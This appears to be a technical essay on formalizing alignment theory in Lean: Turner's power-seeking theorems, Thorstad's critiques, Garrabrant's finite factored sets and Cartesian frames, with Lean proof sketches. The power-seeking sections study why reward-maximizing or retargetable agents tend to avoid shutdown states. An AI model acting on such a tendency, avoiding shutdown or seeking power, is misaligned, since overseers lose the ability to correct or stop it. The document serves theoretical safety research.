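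Discount rates near 1 require definitions that use limits, because the total time in the visit distribution, 1/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1. To show that these limits exist, Turner and colleagues prove that every entry of a visit distribution is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. They also use an older result that, for a fixed reward function, the better of two visit distributions can change at most 2n + 1 times as γ varies, where n is the number of states (13 times in the six-state example). The set of optimal policies therefore changes only finitely many times, and it stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

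These limits matter because exact copies are rare. Suppose we remove the left passage, so that going left leads straight to L. An agent that goes left then spends all its later time in L, while an agent that goes right spends one step in the passage before reaching an end state. No relabelling turns one vector into the other for γ strictly between 0 and 1. In the long run that single step doesn't matter, and right is again optimal in four of the six orderings.

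Turner and colleagues handle this by replacing visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, the limits of (1 − γ) · f as γ approaches 1, which give the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. The best-known conclusion follows from this change. An agent maximizing average reward tends not to stay in any particular state it could stay in forever, provided it can reach another such state. Shutdown is often modelled as a state of this kind. The paper's example is Pac-Man, where a ghost sits to the left and thousands of long-run outcomes lie in other directions.

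The counting argument for average reward is the same half-page argument. Someone could formalize it directly for end states by using each end state's reward as its score. The laborious part is proving that this score describes optimal policies as γ approaches 1.

Two further results would help anyone testing a formal definition. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet at γ = 1 the second action is optimal with probability 2/3 and the first with probability 1/3. This can happen because POWER depends on how much reward an agent can expect, while the probability of optimality depends on how often an action is best. The other result shows why notation needs care. Most reward functions may favour b over a, and most may favour c over b, but these need not be the same reward functions, so few may favour the whole ranking. A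 library that treated "for most" as an ordinary ordering would make false proofs look plausible until the kernel rejected them.

### Retargetable decision rules

The counting step does not require the agent to be optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace the reward function with any parameter θ that permutations can act on, and the two optimal values with any two numbers a(θ) and b(θ), such as the probabilities that an agent ends up in A or in B. A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ such that a(φθ) < b(φθ) whenever a(θ) > b(θ). Every orbit then has at least as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

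A Lean sketch of the theorem and its proof is shorter than the definition of an MDP would be:

```lean
open Finset

theorem most_favour_b {G Θ : Type*} [Group G] [Fintype G]
    [MulAction G Θ] (a b : Θ → ℝ) (φ : G)
    (retarget : ∀ θ, b θ < a θ → a (φ • θ) < b (φ • θ)) (θ : Θ) :
    (univ.filter fun σ : G => b (σ • θ) < a (σ • θ)).card ≤
    (univ.filter fun σ : G => a (σ • θ) < b (σ • θ)).card := by
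  refine card_le_card_of_injOn (φ * ·) (fun σ h => ?_)
    (fun _ _ _ _ h => mul_left_cancel h)
  simpa [mul_smul] using retarget (σ • θ) (by simpa using h)
```

`G` is the group of permutations, and `σ • θ` is the result of applying the permutation σ to the parameter θ. The last lines multiply each permutation that favours A by φ and show that the results are all distinct. The code counts permutations, whereas the paper counts distinct members of an orbit, but this doesn't affect the theorem because every member of an orbit arises from the same number of permutations. The gap in the 2021 lemma cannot occur here because `MulAction G Θ` requires that permuting a parameter in Θ gives a parameter in Θ.

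Turner and colleagues asked in 2021 whether a million suitable relabellings would imply a stronger tendency than one. Turner and Tadepalli prove that they do, if the relabellings never send two parameters that favour A to the same parameter. With n such relabellings, each orbit has at least n times as many parameters favouring B as favouring A. In the table above, swapping L with R1 turns the two left-favouring rows into two right-favouring ones, and swapping L with R2 turns them into the other two, so the ratio is exactly 4 to 2.

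One theorem covers every agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Special cases include maximizers, agents that draw k options at random and take the best, Boltzmann agents (which choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility), and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. The theorem also covers satisficers, which choose at random among options above a threshold, but the paper's caption for the satisficer example wrongly states that two-thirds of the orderings strictly favour the larger set. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3, the satisficer strictly favours the larger set in two of the six orderings and is indifferent in the other four. The theorem still holds because no ordering favours the smaller set.

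The theorem also holds for agents that minimize utility and for an agent that picks an end state at random and ignores its reward, but not for an agent that always goes left. The word "seek" in the title therefore overstates the result, because the tendency can come from the number of outcomes alone, even if the agent has no competence or purpose.

For learning agents, the hard part is showing that the theorem's assumption holds. Turner and Tadepalli work through the opening of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five actions. They consider a simple learner that tries actions and then repeats the one with the best estimated reward. At least four times as many reward functions make it favour the other four actions as make it favour "down". Leaving the first room is harder. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave it, so changing the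 rewards for collecting items could not make it leave. If a learner can explore three more rooms, swapping the rewards for a key and a sword is enough to make it leave. The proofs for this game take several pages each, and some rely on informal descriptions of what an algorithm can find. A formal version would need to model both the game and the training.

Even so, retargetability looks like the better first target. Its core doesn't depend on MDPs, one general theorem yields results for several decision rules, and it doesn't assume optimal behaviour. A formalization could then add finite MDPs as an application, which would probably take a few hundred lines if limited to single reward functions and γ below 1.

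### What Lean already has

No machine-checked proof of a power-seeking theorem appears to be public. Two Lean libraries cover parts of what one would need.

*Formalizing Markov Decision Processes in Lean* describes MDPLib, a library for verifying algorithms for MDPs where the agent cares about risk. All its sample spaces are finite, so measurability questions never arise. It avoids Mathlib's measure-theoretic probability, in part because Lean cannot compute with it. MDPLib's definitions run on rational numbers, so an author could evaluate a small example as a test before proving anything about it. The library includes finite MDPs, expectations and a proof that permuting the sample space leaves an expectation unchanged. If the sample space is a finite collection of reward functions closed under permutation, that lemma replaces the change of variables for integrals.

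MDPLib also has MDP histories, though some proofs about counting them are incomplete. Its published contents don't include value functions, discounting or visit distributions. These would be the main additions, and other projects could use them because they are standard.

Shangtong Zhang's *RL Theory in Lean* accompanies his 2026 paper *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*. It proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, converges with probability 1. It also has basic definitions for finite MDPs and a good deal about Markov chains, including a proof that stationary distributions (those that one step of the chain leaves unchanged) exist. This is the closest existing material to the recurrent state distributions in the 2021 paper.

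Zhang's uniqueness theorem assumes that the chain can get from every state to every other and is aperiodic. Power-seeking examples usually violate the first assumption because they have several states that the agent cannot leave. His existence proof uses long-run averages, which is closer to what the power-seeking theorems need, but someone would still have to connect those averages to the limit of (1 − γ) · f for every policy.

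A more interesting use of Zhang's Q-learning theorem would be to prove a special case of Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture that, under mild conditions, a learning process inherits the tendencies of the decision rule to which it converges. The case of a single orbit without ties is easy. The orbit is finite and each member strictly favours one side in the limit, so after enough training the learner's probabilities favour the same side. Combining this argument with Zhang's convergence proof would give a machine-checked theorem about agents that learn, at least for small environments where the learner keeps sampling every state and action. The result would be only modestly new as mathematics, but the 2021 theorems don't cover learning agents.

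### Objections that a proof could affect

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the mathematics but concludes, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that the theorems give little direct support to a central premise in arguments for existential risk. The premise is that a wide range of agents would pursue some goals far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad's sharpest example is about how to divide the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, each corresponding to a harmless internal activity such as counting sheep. The counting argument now favours entering Dreamland. If real agents would do so, designers have an easy remedy for shutdown avoidance. But if agents would recognise that the sheep-counting states are much alike, the number of states is not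 good evidence about what agents want.

A formal proof could make this objection precise. If L in the six-state example is replaced with five end states that differ only in the number of sheep, and the agent maximizes its average reward, left is optimal in five-sevenths of the orderings of seven distinct rewards. If the five states must share a reward, there is no general tendency either way. For example, when each of them gets 10 and the states on the right get 5 and 0, left is optimal under every permutation that respects the restriction. Merging the five into one state restores the original result, in which right is optimal in four of six orderings. All three results are correct theorems about what is arguably the same situation. A defender of the power-seeking theorems has to say which description is right, and in Lean that choice would at least be visible in the definition of the state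 space.

Formalization would also catch a slip in Thorstad's summary, which defines "most" with a strict inequality but describes it in words as "at least as many". The theorem is false under the strict definition. If all states have the same reward, the orbit has only one member, and it favors neither side, so both counts are 0 and the strict inequality fails. Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on the inequality being strict.

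Another complaint is that the theorems treat agents clever enough to overpower humanity as simple reward maximizers. Turner's criticism of his own work goes further. In May 2023 he added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which presents the theory informally. He called it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Rewards adjust a neural network during training, but they don't guarantee that the trained network will try to obtain reward, especially in situations unlike those it trained on.

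The 2022 paper offers a partial reply. It allows the reward function to be a setting of the training process, and the theorem depends only on whether permuting that setting changes which outcomes the trained agents bring about. It doesn't require the assumption that an agent wants reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would give advanced agents different internal goals, and that such agents would tend to seek power for most settings. Thorstad answers that this needs a separate argument. He is right about the theorem's limits, since a proof can derive the tendency to seek power from retargetability but cannot show that a large neural network is retargetable. Experiments could help establish that by training networks with permuted rewards and observing what changes.

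### Objections that it could not

The count gives every member of an orbit the same weight, an assumption Thorstad calls designer neutrality, but designers choose reward functions with some care. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. How hard it is to find one is an engineering question. Given a formal theorem, anyone could assign different weights to the members of an orbit, but the weights would have to come from outside the theorem.

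Thorstad also doubts that the count is informative about agents with some moral understanding. Someone who meets an old lady can help, insult, mug or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but nobody infers that a decent person is likely to harm her. The analogy is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that an agent's good behaviour depends on getting its goals right, because the example is compatible with that claim.

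A proof checker also cannot detect the difference between POWER and power over people. POWER measures how well an agent could do by its own standards. It is defined without reference to other agents, and an agent can have a lot of it without anyone else losing any. It also includes every success that some policy would achieve, even if the agent could never find that policy. By that measure, anyone who can fill in a lottery form has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of numbers will win. Turner and colleagues recognize this and define a second version, which counts only what the agent can achieve with the policies it knows. A forum post, *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies*, argues that such mismatches matter little for merely proving a theorem but a great deal for predicting what future AI systems will do.

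## Finite factored sets: simple definitions with one hard theorem

Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference uses statistical data to work out which variables influence others, and so which came first, but someone must first choose the variables. Scott Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) proposes a method that starts with only a finite set of possible worlds and a probability distribution on it. Every way of dividing up the set counts as a variable, and the method looks for a way to describe the set by independent coordinates. Most of the theory is elementary set theory, but the original proof of the main theorem factors polynomials in many variables.

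### Factorizations

A partition of a set S divides it into nonempty parts that don't overlap. Grouping the elements of S by a variable's value gives a partition, and Garrabrant treats that partition as the variable. The notation b(s) means the part of partition b that contains the element s.

A factorization of S is a set B of partitions, its factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always leaves exactly one element of S that lies in all the chosen parts. In other words, the map

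s ↦ (b(s) for every b in B)

is a bijection from S to the product of the factors. No factor may have exactly one part, since it would carry no information. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization.

Take the four strings of two bits, 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are three ways to partition them into two pairs:

- L sorts them by the left bit: {00, 01} and {10, 11}.
- R sorts them by the right bit: {00, 10} and {01, 11}.
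- D sorts them by whether the bits differ (their exclusive-or): {00, 11} and {01, 10}.

Any two of these form a factorization. With L and D, for example, 10 is the only string whose left bit is 1 and whose bits differ. All three together do not form one, because no string has 0 for both bits and also has bits that differ. The only other factorization is the trivial one, whose single factor puts each string in its own part, so there are four in all.

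A set of six elements has 61 factorizations. Apart from the trivial one, each arranges the elements in a grid of two rows and three columns. There are 720 ways to fill the grid, but reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the factorization, so 720/(2 · 6) = 60 remain. For eight elements, Garrabrant's table gives 1,681, which consists of 1 trivial factorization, 840 two-by-four grids and 840 two-by-two-by-two cubes.

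A computer can confirm the count of 61, but not by trying every set of partitions, because six elements have 203 partitions and therefore 2²⁰³ sets of them. The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to 6, so the only candidates are the trivial factorization and 2,790 pairs of a two-part and a three-part partition. Lean's `decide` tactic can probably check these inside the kernel, without trusting compiled code, the option that made the false proof of Fermat's theorem possible. This also tests the definition with little effort. If the definition failed to exclude one-part factors, the count would be 122, because the one-part partition could be added to every factorization.

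### Histories and time

Given two elements s and t and a set C of factors, let mix(C, s, t) be the element that agrees with s on the factors in C and with t on all the others. Garrabrant calls this a chimera function. C generates a partition X if mix(C, s, t) is always in the same part of X as s, which means that the factors in C are enough to determine X. The history h(X) is the smallest set of factors that generates X. The definitions of orthogonality and time order follow:

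X ⊥ Y means h(X) ∩ h(Y) = ∅,

X ≤ Y means h(X) ⊆ h(Y).

Orthogonal variables depend on no common factor. X is before Y if Y depends on everything that X depends on, and strictly before Y if Y also depends on something more. For the two bits, the answers vary with the factorization:

| Factors | h(L) | h(R) | h(D) | Orthogonal pair | Strictly last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L and R | {L} | {R} | {L, R} | L and R | D |
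| L and D | {L} | {L, D} | {D} | L and D | R |
| R and D | {R, D} | {R} | {D} | R and D | L |
| the trivial factor T | {T} | {T} | {T} | none | none |

To infer time from data, one has to find what holds in every factored set that fits the data. Suppose we know that L and D are orthogonal and that D is not constant. R and D together determine L, so h(L) ⊆ h(R) ∪ h(D). Since h(L) and h(D) don't overlap, h(L) ⊆ h(R). The same argument with L and D exchanged gives h(D) ⊆ h(R). D is not constant, so h(D) contains a factor, which is in h(R) but not in h(L). The left bit is therefore strictly before the right bit, even if the model has hidden factors.

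Calling this relation "time" is an interpretation that the kernel can't check. Garrabrant supports it with a second characterization: X is before Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. The proof takes a few lines, because any factor in h(X) but not in h(Y) is orthogonal to Y but not to X.

### Conditional orthogonality

Conditioning on an event E means keeping only the elements of E. Write X|E for the partition X restricted to E. C generates X|E if, for all s and t in E, mix(C, s, t) is in E and in the same part of X as s. The history h(X|E) is again the smallest such C, and

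X ⊥ Y | Z means h(X|z) ∩ h(Y|z) = ∅ for every part z of Z.

The requirement that mixing never leaves E is easy to overlook, but without it there may be no smallest generating set. Suppose the factors L and R are the left and right bits, and E is the event {00, 11} that the bits agree. Within E, either bit determines the left bit, so without the requirement both {L} and {R} would generate L|E, but their intersection, the empty set, would not. The requirement rules out both, because mixing the left bit of 00 with the right bit of 11 gives 01, which is outside E. Only {L, R} generates L|E, so the two bits are orthogonal but not orthogonal given E.

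Garrabrant's own proofs show how easily this happens. He correctly states the criterion for generating a restricted partition, which has two parts, one of them the requirement about mixing. In the next proof he quotes the criterion without that part. The results he derives are true, but Lean would not accept the shortened criterion.

### The fundamental theorem

A distribution P factors in the same way as the set if its factors are independent:

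P(s) = the product of P(b(s)) over all factors b.

The fundamental theorem says that X ⊥ Y | Z holds exactly when

P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z)

for every such P and all parts x of X, y of Y and z of Z. This equation is the usual definition of conditional independence, multiplied out so that it still makes sense when P(z) is 0.

One direction needs only finite sets and multiplication. Assume X ⊥ Y | Z, fix a part z of Z, and let J be h(X|z). Taking the coordinates in J from one element of z and the rest from another always gives an element of z, so z is a product z₁ × z₂, where z₁ covers the coordinates in J and z₂ the rest. Within z, membership in x depends only on the coordinates in J, so x ∩ z = x₁ × z₂ for some x₁. Since h(Y|z) is disjoint from J, y ∩ z = z₁ × y₂ for some y₂, and therefore x ∩ y ∩ z = x₁ × y₂. P is a product across the two groups of coordinates, so both sides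 of the equation equal P(x₁) · P(y₂) · P(z₁) · P(z₂).

To prove the converse, Garrabrant must derive a fact about sets from equations about numbers, and he uses polynomials to do it. He gives each part of each factor a symbol. He represents an element as the product of the symbols for the parts that contain it, and an event E as Q(E), the sum of the products for its elements. For the two bits with factors L and R, the event that the bits agree is l₀r₀ + l₁r₁, and the whole set is (l₀ + l₁)(r₀ + r₁). The proof then goes as follows.

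1. If the independence equation holds for every P, then Q(x ∩ z) · Q(y ∩ z) − Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) · Q(z) is 0 for all positive values of the symbols. A polynomial that is 0 throughout an open region is the zero polynomial, so the equation holds between the polynomials themselves.
2. Q(z) therefore divides Q(x ∩ z) · Q(y ∩ z).
3. Split Q(z) into irreducible polynomials, those that don't split further. Each one uses the symbols of a separate block of factors, where a block is a smallest nonempty set over which mixing never leaves z. The polynomial l₀r₀ + l₁r₁ is irreducible, so L and R form one block there.
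4. Suppose some factor b is in both h(X|z) and h(Y|z), and let p be the irreducible polynomial whose block contains b. Polynomials factor uniquely, so for each x and y, p divides Q(x ∩ z) or Q(y ∩ z). It follows that p divides Q(x ∩ z) for every x, or Q(y ∩ z) for every y.
5. Say it divides Q(x ∩ z) for every x. Then the factors in this block have no effect on X within z, and the others generate X|z. So b is not in h(X|z) after all, which is a contradiction.

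The theorem has to require independence in *every* distribution that factors this way, as the two bits show. With L and R as factors, subtracting the two sides of the equation for "the left bit is 0" and "the bits agree" gives

l₀ · l₁ · (r₀ + r₁) · (r₁ − r₀).

This is not the zero polynomial, so L and D are not orthogonal. But it is 0 when r₀ = r₁, so a fair right-hand coin makes L and D independent by coincidence. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, use the same example but bias the wrong coin. They say that the first coin stops being independent of the exclusive-or if it lands on 0 with probability 51%. By the formula, the first coin's bias makes no difference while the second is fair. Their point would be correct if they biased the second coin instead.

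### A proof without unique factorization

*Factored Space Models* also contains a second proof of the converse, by co-author Matthias Mayer. It needs only polynomials in one variable, so it seems a much better basis for formalization.

Call a factor irrelevant to an event A given C if changing that factor's distribution, and nothing else, never changes P(A | C). Assume that A and B are independent given C in every distribution that factors. Let P and Q be two such distributions that differ only in factor i and give C positive probability. Their average also factors, so the independence equation holds for it too. Expanding that equation and cancelling leaves

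(P(A | C) − Q(A | C)) · (Q(B | C) − P(B | C)) = 0.

So this change to factor i cannot affect both A and B. Suppose it affects A. Small adjustments to P and Q preserve that effect, so B stays unaffected for all nearby pairs. Along a straight line from P and Q towards any other pair that differs only in factor i, the effect on B, multiplied out to remove fractions, is a polynomial in the distance travelled. This polynomial is 0 at infinitely many points near the start, so it is 0 everywhere, and i is irrelevant to B.

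It remains to show that the relevant factors are exactly the history. It is easy to prove that every relevant factor belongs to the history. The converse takes up most of the appendix because it requires showing that mixing elements of C over the relevant factors always gives an element of C. Mayer does this by conditioning a strictly positive distribution on C, showing that the result splits into two independent pieces, and reading off the elements with positive probability.

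Even this more elementary proof has a gap in a case that readers would normally skip. One lemma shows that a mixture of two distributions gives C positive probability by bounding that probability from below by a sum of two products, one from each distribution. If there are no factors, the space has a single element and both products are empty, so each equals 1 and the bound becomes the false inequality 1 ≥ 2. The probability is still positive, so a separate line for this case would repair the proof.

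### A formal version

The first decision is whether to represent a partition as a set of parts, as Garrabrant does, or as an equivalence relation, which Lean calls a `Setoid`. Mathematicians switch between these without comment, but Nextjournal's *Finite Decidable Setoids*, a notebook for the proof assistant Agda, describes the correspondence as less obvious to formalize. The notation could also cause errors, because Garrabrant puts finer partitions above coarser ones, against the usual convention, and writes ∨ for the common refinement. Mathlib orders equivalence relations the other way, so a literal translation of ∨ would merge parts instead of splitting them.

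Functions are easier. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the elements of S by their coordinates and represent a variable as any function of them. In Lean this becomes:

```lean
variable {I : Type*} [Fintype I] [DecidableEq I]
  {Ω : I → Type*} {α : Type*}

def Generates (J : Finset I) (X : (∀ i, Ω i) → α)
    (E : Set (∀ i, Ω i)) : Prop :=
  ∀ s ∈ E, ∀ t ∈ E,
    J.piecewise s t ∈ E ∧ X (J.piecewise s t) = X s

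def history (X : (∀ i, Ω i) → α) (E : Set (∀ i, Ω i)) : Set I :=
  {i | ∀ J : Finset I, Generates J X E → i ∈ J}

theorem Generates.inter {J K : Finset I} {X : (∀ i, Ω i) → α}
    {E : Set (∀ i, Ω i)}
    (hJ : Generates J X E) (hK : Generates K X E) :
    Generates (J ∩ K) X E := by
  intro s hs t ht
  have h : (J ∩ K).piecewise s t =
      J.piecewise (K.piecewise s t) t := by
    funext i
    by_cases hi : i ∈ J <;> by_cases hk : i ∈ K <;>
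      simp [Finset.piecewise, hi, hk]
  obtain ⟨h₁, h₂⟩ := hK s hs t ht
  obtain ⟨h₃, h₄⟩ := hJ _ h₁ t ht
  rw [h]
  exact ⟨h₃, h₄.trans h₂⟩
```

`I` is the set of factors, `Ω i` is the set of values of factor `i`, and `∀ i, Ω i` is the type of elements with one value for each factor. The chimera function is in Mathlib as `piecewise`. The theorem is that if J and K are generating sets, so is J ∩ K, because mixing over J ∩ K is the same as mixing over K and then over J. There are finitely many sets of factors, and the full set always generates, so the history is a generating set and therefore the smallest one.

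Functions create a different problem, because a function may have possible values that it never takes. Garrabrant proves as a lemma that if X and Y have disjoint histories, then learning which part of Y an element is in doesn't change the history of X. A part is never empty, but the event that a function equals a value it never takes is empty, and every history given an empty event is empty. So the formal lemma must be restricted to the values that Y takes.

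Counting factorizations does require partitions, because two different functions can sort the elements into the same groups. It also requires care with very small sets. A one-element set has only a one-part partition, which can't be a factor, so its only factorization has no factors. The empty set has a single partition, which has no parts. Garrabrant's rule excludes only partitions with exactly one part, so this partition can be a factor. Mathlib's `Nontrivial` means "has at least two elements". Using it here would exclude the partition with no parts and leave the empty set without a factorization, so Garrabrant's proposition that every set has a unique trivial factorization would be false.

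Much of the rest exists already. Mathlib's `Finset` supplies finite sums and products. *Cartesian products*, a section of a Lean companion to the textbook *Analysis I*, introduces n-fold products and relates them to Mathlib's versions. `IsDist` from the quantilizer sketch can describe the distribution of each factor. Mathlib also has unique factorization for polynomials in several variables and the fact that a nonzero polynomial in one variable has finitely many roots. Mathlib lacks everything about histories and, for the 2021 proof, the link between blocks of factors and irreducible polynomials. Garrabrant proves that link by tracking which symbols appear in which terms, which is clear on paper but would probably be tedious to formalize in Lean.

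### Which half makes a cheap pilot

No formalization of finite factored sets appears to be public in Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Agda.

The definitions, the existence of histories, the two-bit example and the step from orthogonality to independence would probably take 300 to 500 lines. A small pilot could also include Garrabrant's five rules for conditional orthogonality. Under one of these rules, if X is orthogonal to Y and to W given Z, then X is orthogonal to Y and W together given Z. Ordinary independence doesn't always satisfy this rule. With two fair coins, L is independent of R and of D, but R and D together determine L. Garrabrant and colleagues save space by citing the fundamental theorem for the other four rules. A pilot that omits the hard half of that theorem would have to follow the direct proofs from 2021.

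Even by Mayer's route, proving the converse might take another 1,000 to 2,000 lines, which is a lot for a pilot project by someone learning Lean. At the Poincaré project's price of just under a cent per line, a proof agent would write 2,000 lines for less than $20, though someone would still need to spend time checking the statement.

The converse is worth the extra work because it tests the definition of a history more strictly. The easy direction would hold even if every history were defined as the full set of factors, because almost nothing would then be orthogonal and there would be almost nothing to prove. The converse would fail under that definition, since it requires a history to leave out every factor that makes no difference. The quantilizer's cost bound was a weak test in the same way, and its optimality theorem filled the gap, but proving that theorem took only a few lines of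 algebra.

### What the theorem adds to causal graphs

In Pearl's approach, a causal graph has variables as its nodes and arrows from causes to effects. A rule called d-separation determines which variables must be independent in every distribution that fits the graph. The rule works well unless one variable is a function of others.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with many measurements X, their average Y, and a third variable Z equal to Y plus independent noise. X carries no further information about Z once Y is known, and Y carries none once X is known, because X determines Y. Yet X and Y together do carry information about Z. These three facts cannot all hold under d-separation, so no graph represents the situation exactly. Histories can represent it, which matters for describing a system at several levels of detail, such as a gas by its molecules and by its temperature.

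Garrabrant and colleagues turn an ordinary graph into a factored space with one factor for each node and each combination of its parents' values. Nodes are then conditionally orthogonal exactly when they are d-separated, and one node is strictly before another exactly when it is the other's ancestor. The number of factors can be large, since a node with ten binary parents needs 1,024.

They also say that the classical theorem about d-separation follows from theirs. The printed argument is circular, because their proof that the two notions coincide uses the classical theorem. They mention that a direct proof is possible but don't give one. A formalization would have to supply that proof to derive the classical theorem as a corollary. This would arguably be its most useful contribution, because many more people use causal graphs than factored sets.

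The theorem concerns independence in every distribution that factors, but data come from only one distribution, so the theorem doesn't turn data directly into knowledge about time. *Factored Space Models* requires independence only throughout some small open region of distributions, but that is still more than one distribution. Garrabrant names the uniform distribution on four elements as a serious obstacle. In that distribution, L, R and D are pairwise independent, but no factored set makes all three pairs orthogonal. He also left open whether any algorithm can always decide, from a list of which variables are orthogonal, whether one variable must come before another.

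### Infinite spaces

Factored space models are still finite. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends the theory to infinite spaces and any number of factors, which requires changing the definition of history.

In an infinite sequence of coin tosses, the event that only finitely many land heads can be determined without looking at any one particular coin. Every coin is therefore missing from some generating set, so the intersection of all generating sets is empty, even though the empty set does not determine the event. If the history were defined as that intersection, it would be empty, and the event would be orthogonal to itself. Garrabrant suspects that this may be a feature, since by Kolmogorov's zero–one law such an event has probability 0 or 1 whenever the tosses are independent.

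The events "every coin lands heads" and "no coin lands heads" cause a worse problem. Both depend on every coin, so their histories overlap. But at least one of them has probability 0 whenever the tosses are independent, so the two events are independent in every distribution that factors, and the fundamental theorem fails.

Mayer fixes a reference distribution and considers only distributions that give probability 0 to the same events as it does. A history becomes a set of factors that can vary with the value of the conditioning variable, and two histories count as equal if, for each factor, they differ only with probability 0. With these changes the theorem holds again. The proof uses conditional expectations, Zorn's lemma and Kakutani's theorem on infinite products of probability measures, so this version belongs with the heavier theories.

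A finite formalization would be useful in practice, even though it is redundant in principle because Mayer derives the finite theory as a special case. Both of his proofs define the irrelevant factors, prove the theorem for them and then show that the history is their complement, so the finite lemmas would give an infinite formalization a tested outline, though most of the proofs would need rewriting. The finite version could also help catch errors in the larger theory. For example, Mayer's summary of the finite case reverses the order of time by making Y an ancestor of X when h(X) ⊆ h(Y), and a graph with two nodes and one arrow is a counterexample. The 2021 proof by unique factorization would not help in these ways, so a formalization should begin with the product version. The product version's definitions also suit Cartesian frames, because a factored space with two factors and a function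 to possible worlds is a Cartesian frame once someone specifies which factor is the agent.

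## Cartesian frames: a formalization finished in 2021

Before his work on finite factored sets, Garrabrant published twelve posts about Cartesian frames on the AI Alignment Forum in October and November 2020. In the usual mathematical model, an agent has a fixed boundary through which observations come in and actions go out. That model is awkward for a football player, who is an agent, belongs to a team that is also an agent, and is part of the environment for every other player. A Cartesian frame is one way of dividing a world into agent and environment, and the theory compares different divisions of the same world.

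Ramana Kumar, then a researcher at DeepMind, formalized the theory in HOL4, which is based on higher-order logic. DeepMind published the result in 2021, so enough time has passed to see what came of it.

### Agents as tables

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that maps each option a and state e to a world, written a · e. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild note in *Cartesian Frames* (2021) that mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces, which generalize matrices and have close ties to linear logic.

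This frame is a variant of Garrabrant's umbrella example:

| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Check | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The third option is a policy: look outside, and take the umbrella only if it is raining.

A property of the world is a subset S of W. The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside it. It controls S if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because it can choose Take or Leave. By choosing Check it can also ensure that it has an umbrella exactly when it rains. It can't prevent this, because in every row it has the right equipment for at least one kind of weather.

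What the agent observes also depends on which rows the table has. The agent observes S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the resulting world is in S, and the same world as a₁ otherwise. When S is rain, Check is such an option for a₀ = Take and a₁ = Leave. If the two are swapped, the agent needs an option that takes the umbrella only in the sun. The table has no such row, so by this definition the agent does not observe rain. Adding that row would make rain observable.

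If the environment has at least one state, no property is both controllable and observable. To prove this, suppose S is both, and pick any state e. Since S is controllable, some option a₀ prevents S and some option a₁ ensures it. Since S is observable, some option a copies a₀ when S holds and a₁ when it does not. If a · e is in S, it equals a₀ · e, which is not in S. If a · e is not in S, it equals a₁ · e, which is in S, so both cases are contradictory.

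Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) treats this as a hint of time, because whatever an agent can observe must come before whatever it can control. The result depends on the easily forgotten assumption that the environment is nonempty. In a table with rows but no columns, every property is both controllable and observable.

### Morphisms and duplicate rows

A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) lets the agent of C stand in for the agent of D. It consists of a function g from A to B and a function h in the other direction, from F to E, such that

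a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for all a in A and f in F. If we delete Check from the umbrella table, the two-row frame that remains has a morphism into the original one, which leaves each option and each kind of weather as it was. No morphism goes the other way, because the smaller frame has no row to match Check.

Now suppose the worlds record only whether the person gets wet:

| | Rain | Sun |
| --- | --- | --- |
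| Take | dry | dry |
| Leave | wet | dry |
| Check | dry | dry |

Take and Check are now duplicates. Garrabrant calls two frames biextensionally equivalent if, after removing all duplicates, their tables are the same except for the names of rows and columns. This table is therefore equivalent to one with two rows.

A second definition gives the same relation without deleting anything. C and D are equivalent if there are morphisms (g, h) from C to D and (j, k) from D to C such that j(g(a)) · e = a · e for all a and e, and likewise for D. In the example, g sends both Take and Check to the one remaining dry row, and j sends that row back to Take, which has the same entries as Check. This definition is more convenient in a proof assistant because it doesn't require constructing sets of equivalence classes.

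### Subagents and the decomposition theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob share the umbrella, so the original table describes what they can do as a couple. They have agreed not to check the weather. Ann can either leave the umbrella at home or let Bob decide:

| | Bob says take | Bob says leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask Bob | Take | Leave |
| Leave it | Leave | Leave |

Each entry in this second table, Z, is an option in the first. Combining the two gives Ann's own frame, which has two rows and four columns, with one column for each pair of Bob's answer and the weather. C is a subagent of D if some table Z of D's options, combined with D in this way, gives a frame equivalent to C.

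*Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's sixth post (2020), applies this definition to two relationships. An agent that commits to fewer options becomes an additive subagent of its earlier self, and its table is the old one with rows deleted. A member of a team is a multiplicative subagent, and in this case Z has to use every option of the team at least once.

Garrabrant and his co-authors proved a decomposition theorem: C is a subagent of D exactly when C is a multiplicative subagent of some frame M that is an additive subagent of D. In other words, one can always describe a subagent as a member of a team that has made a commitment.

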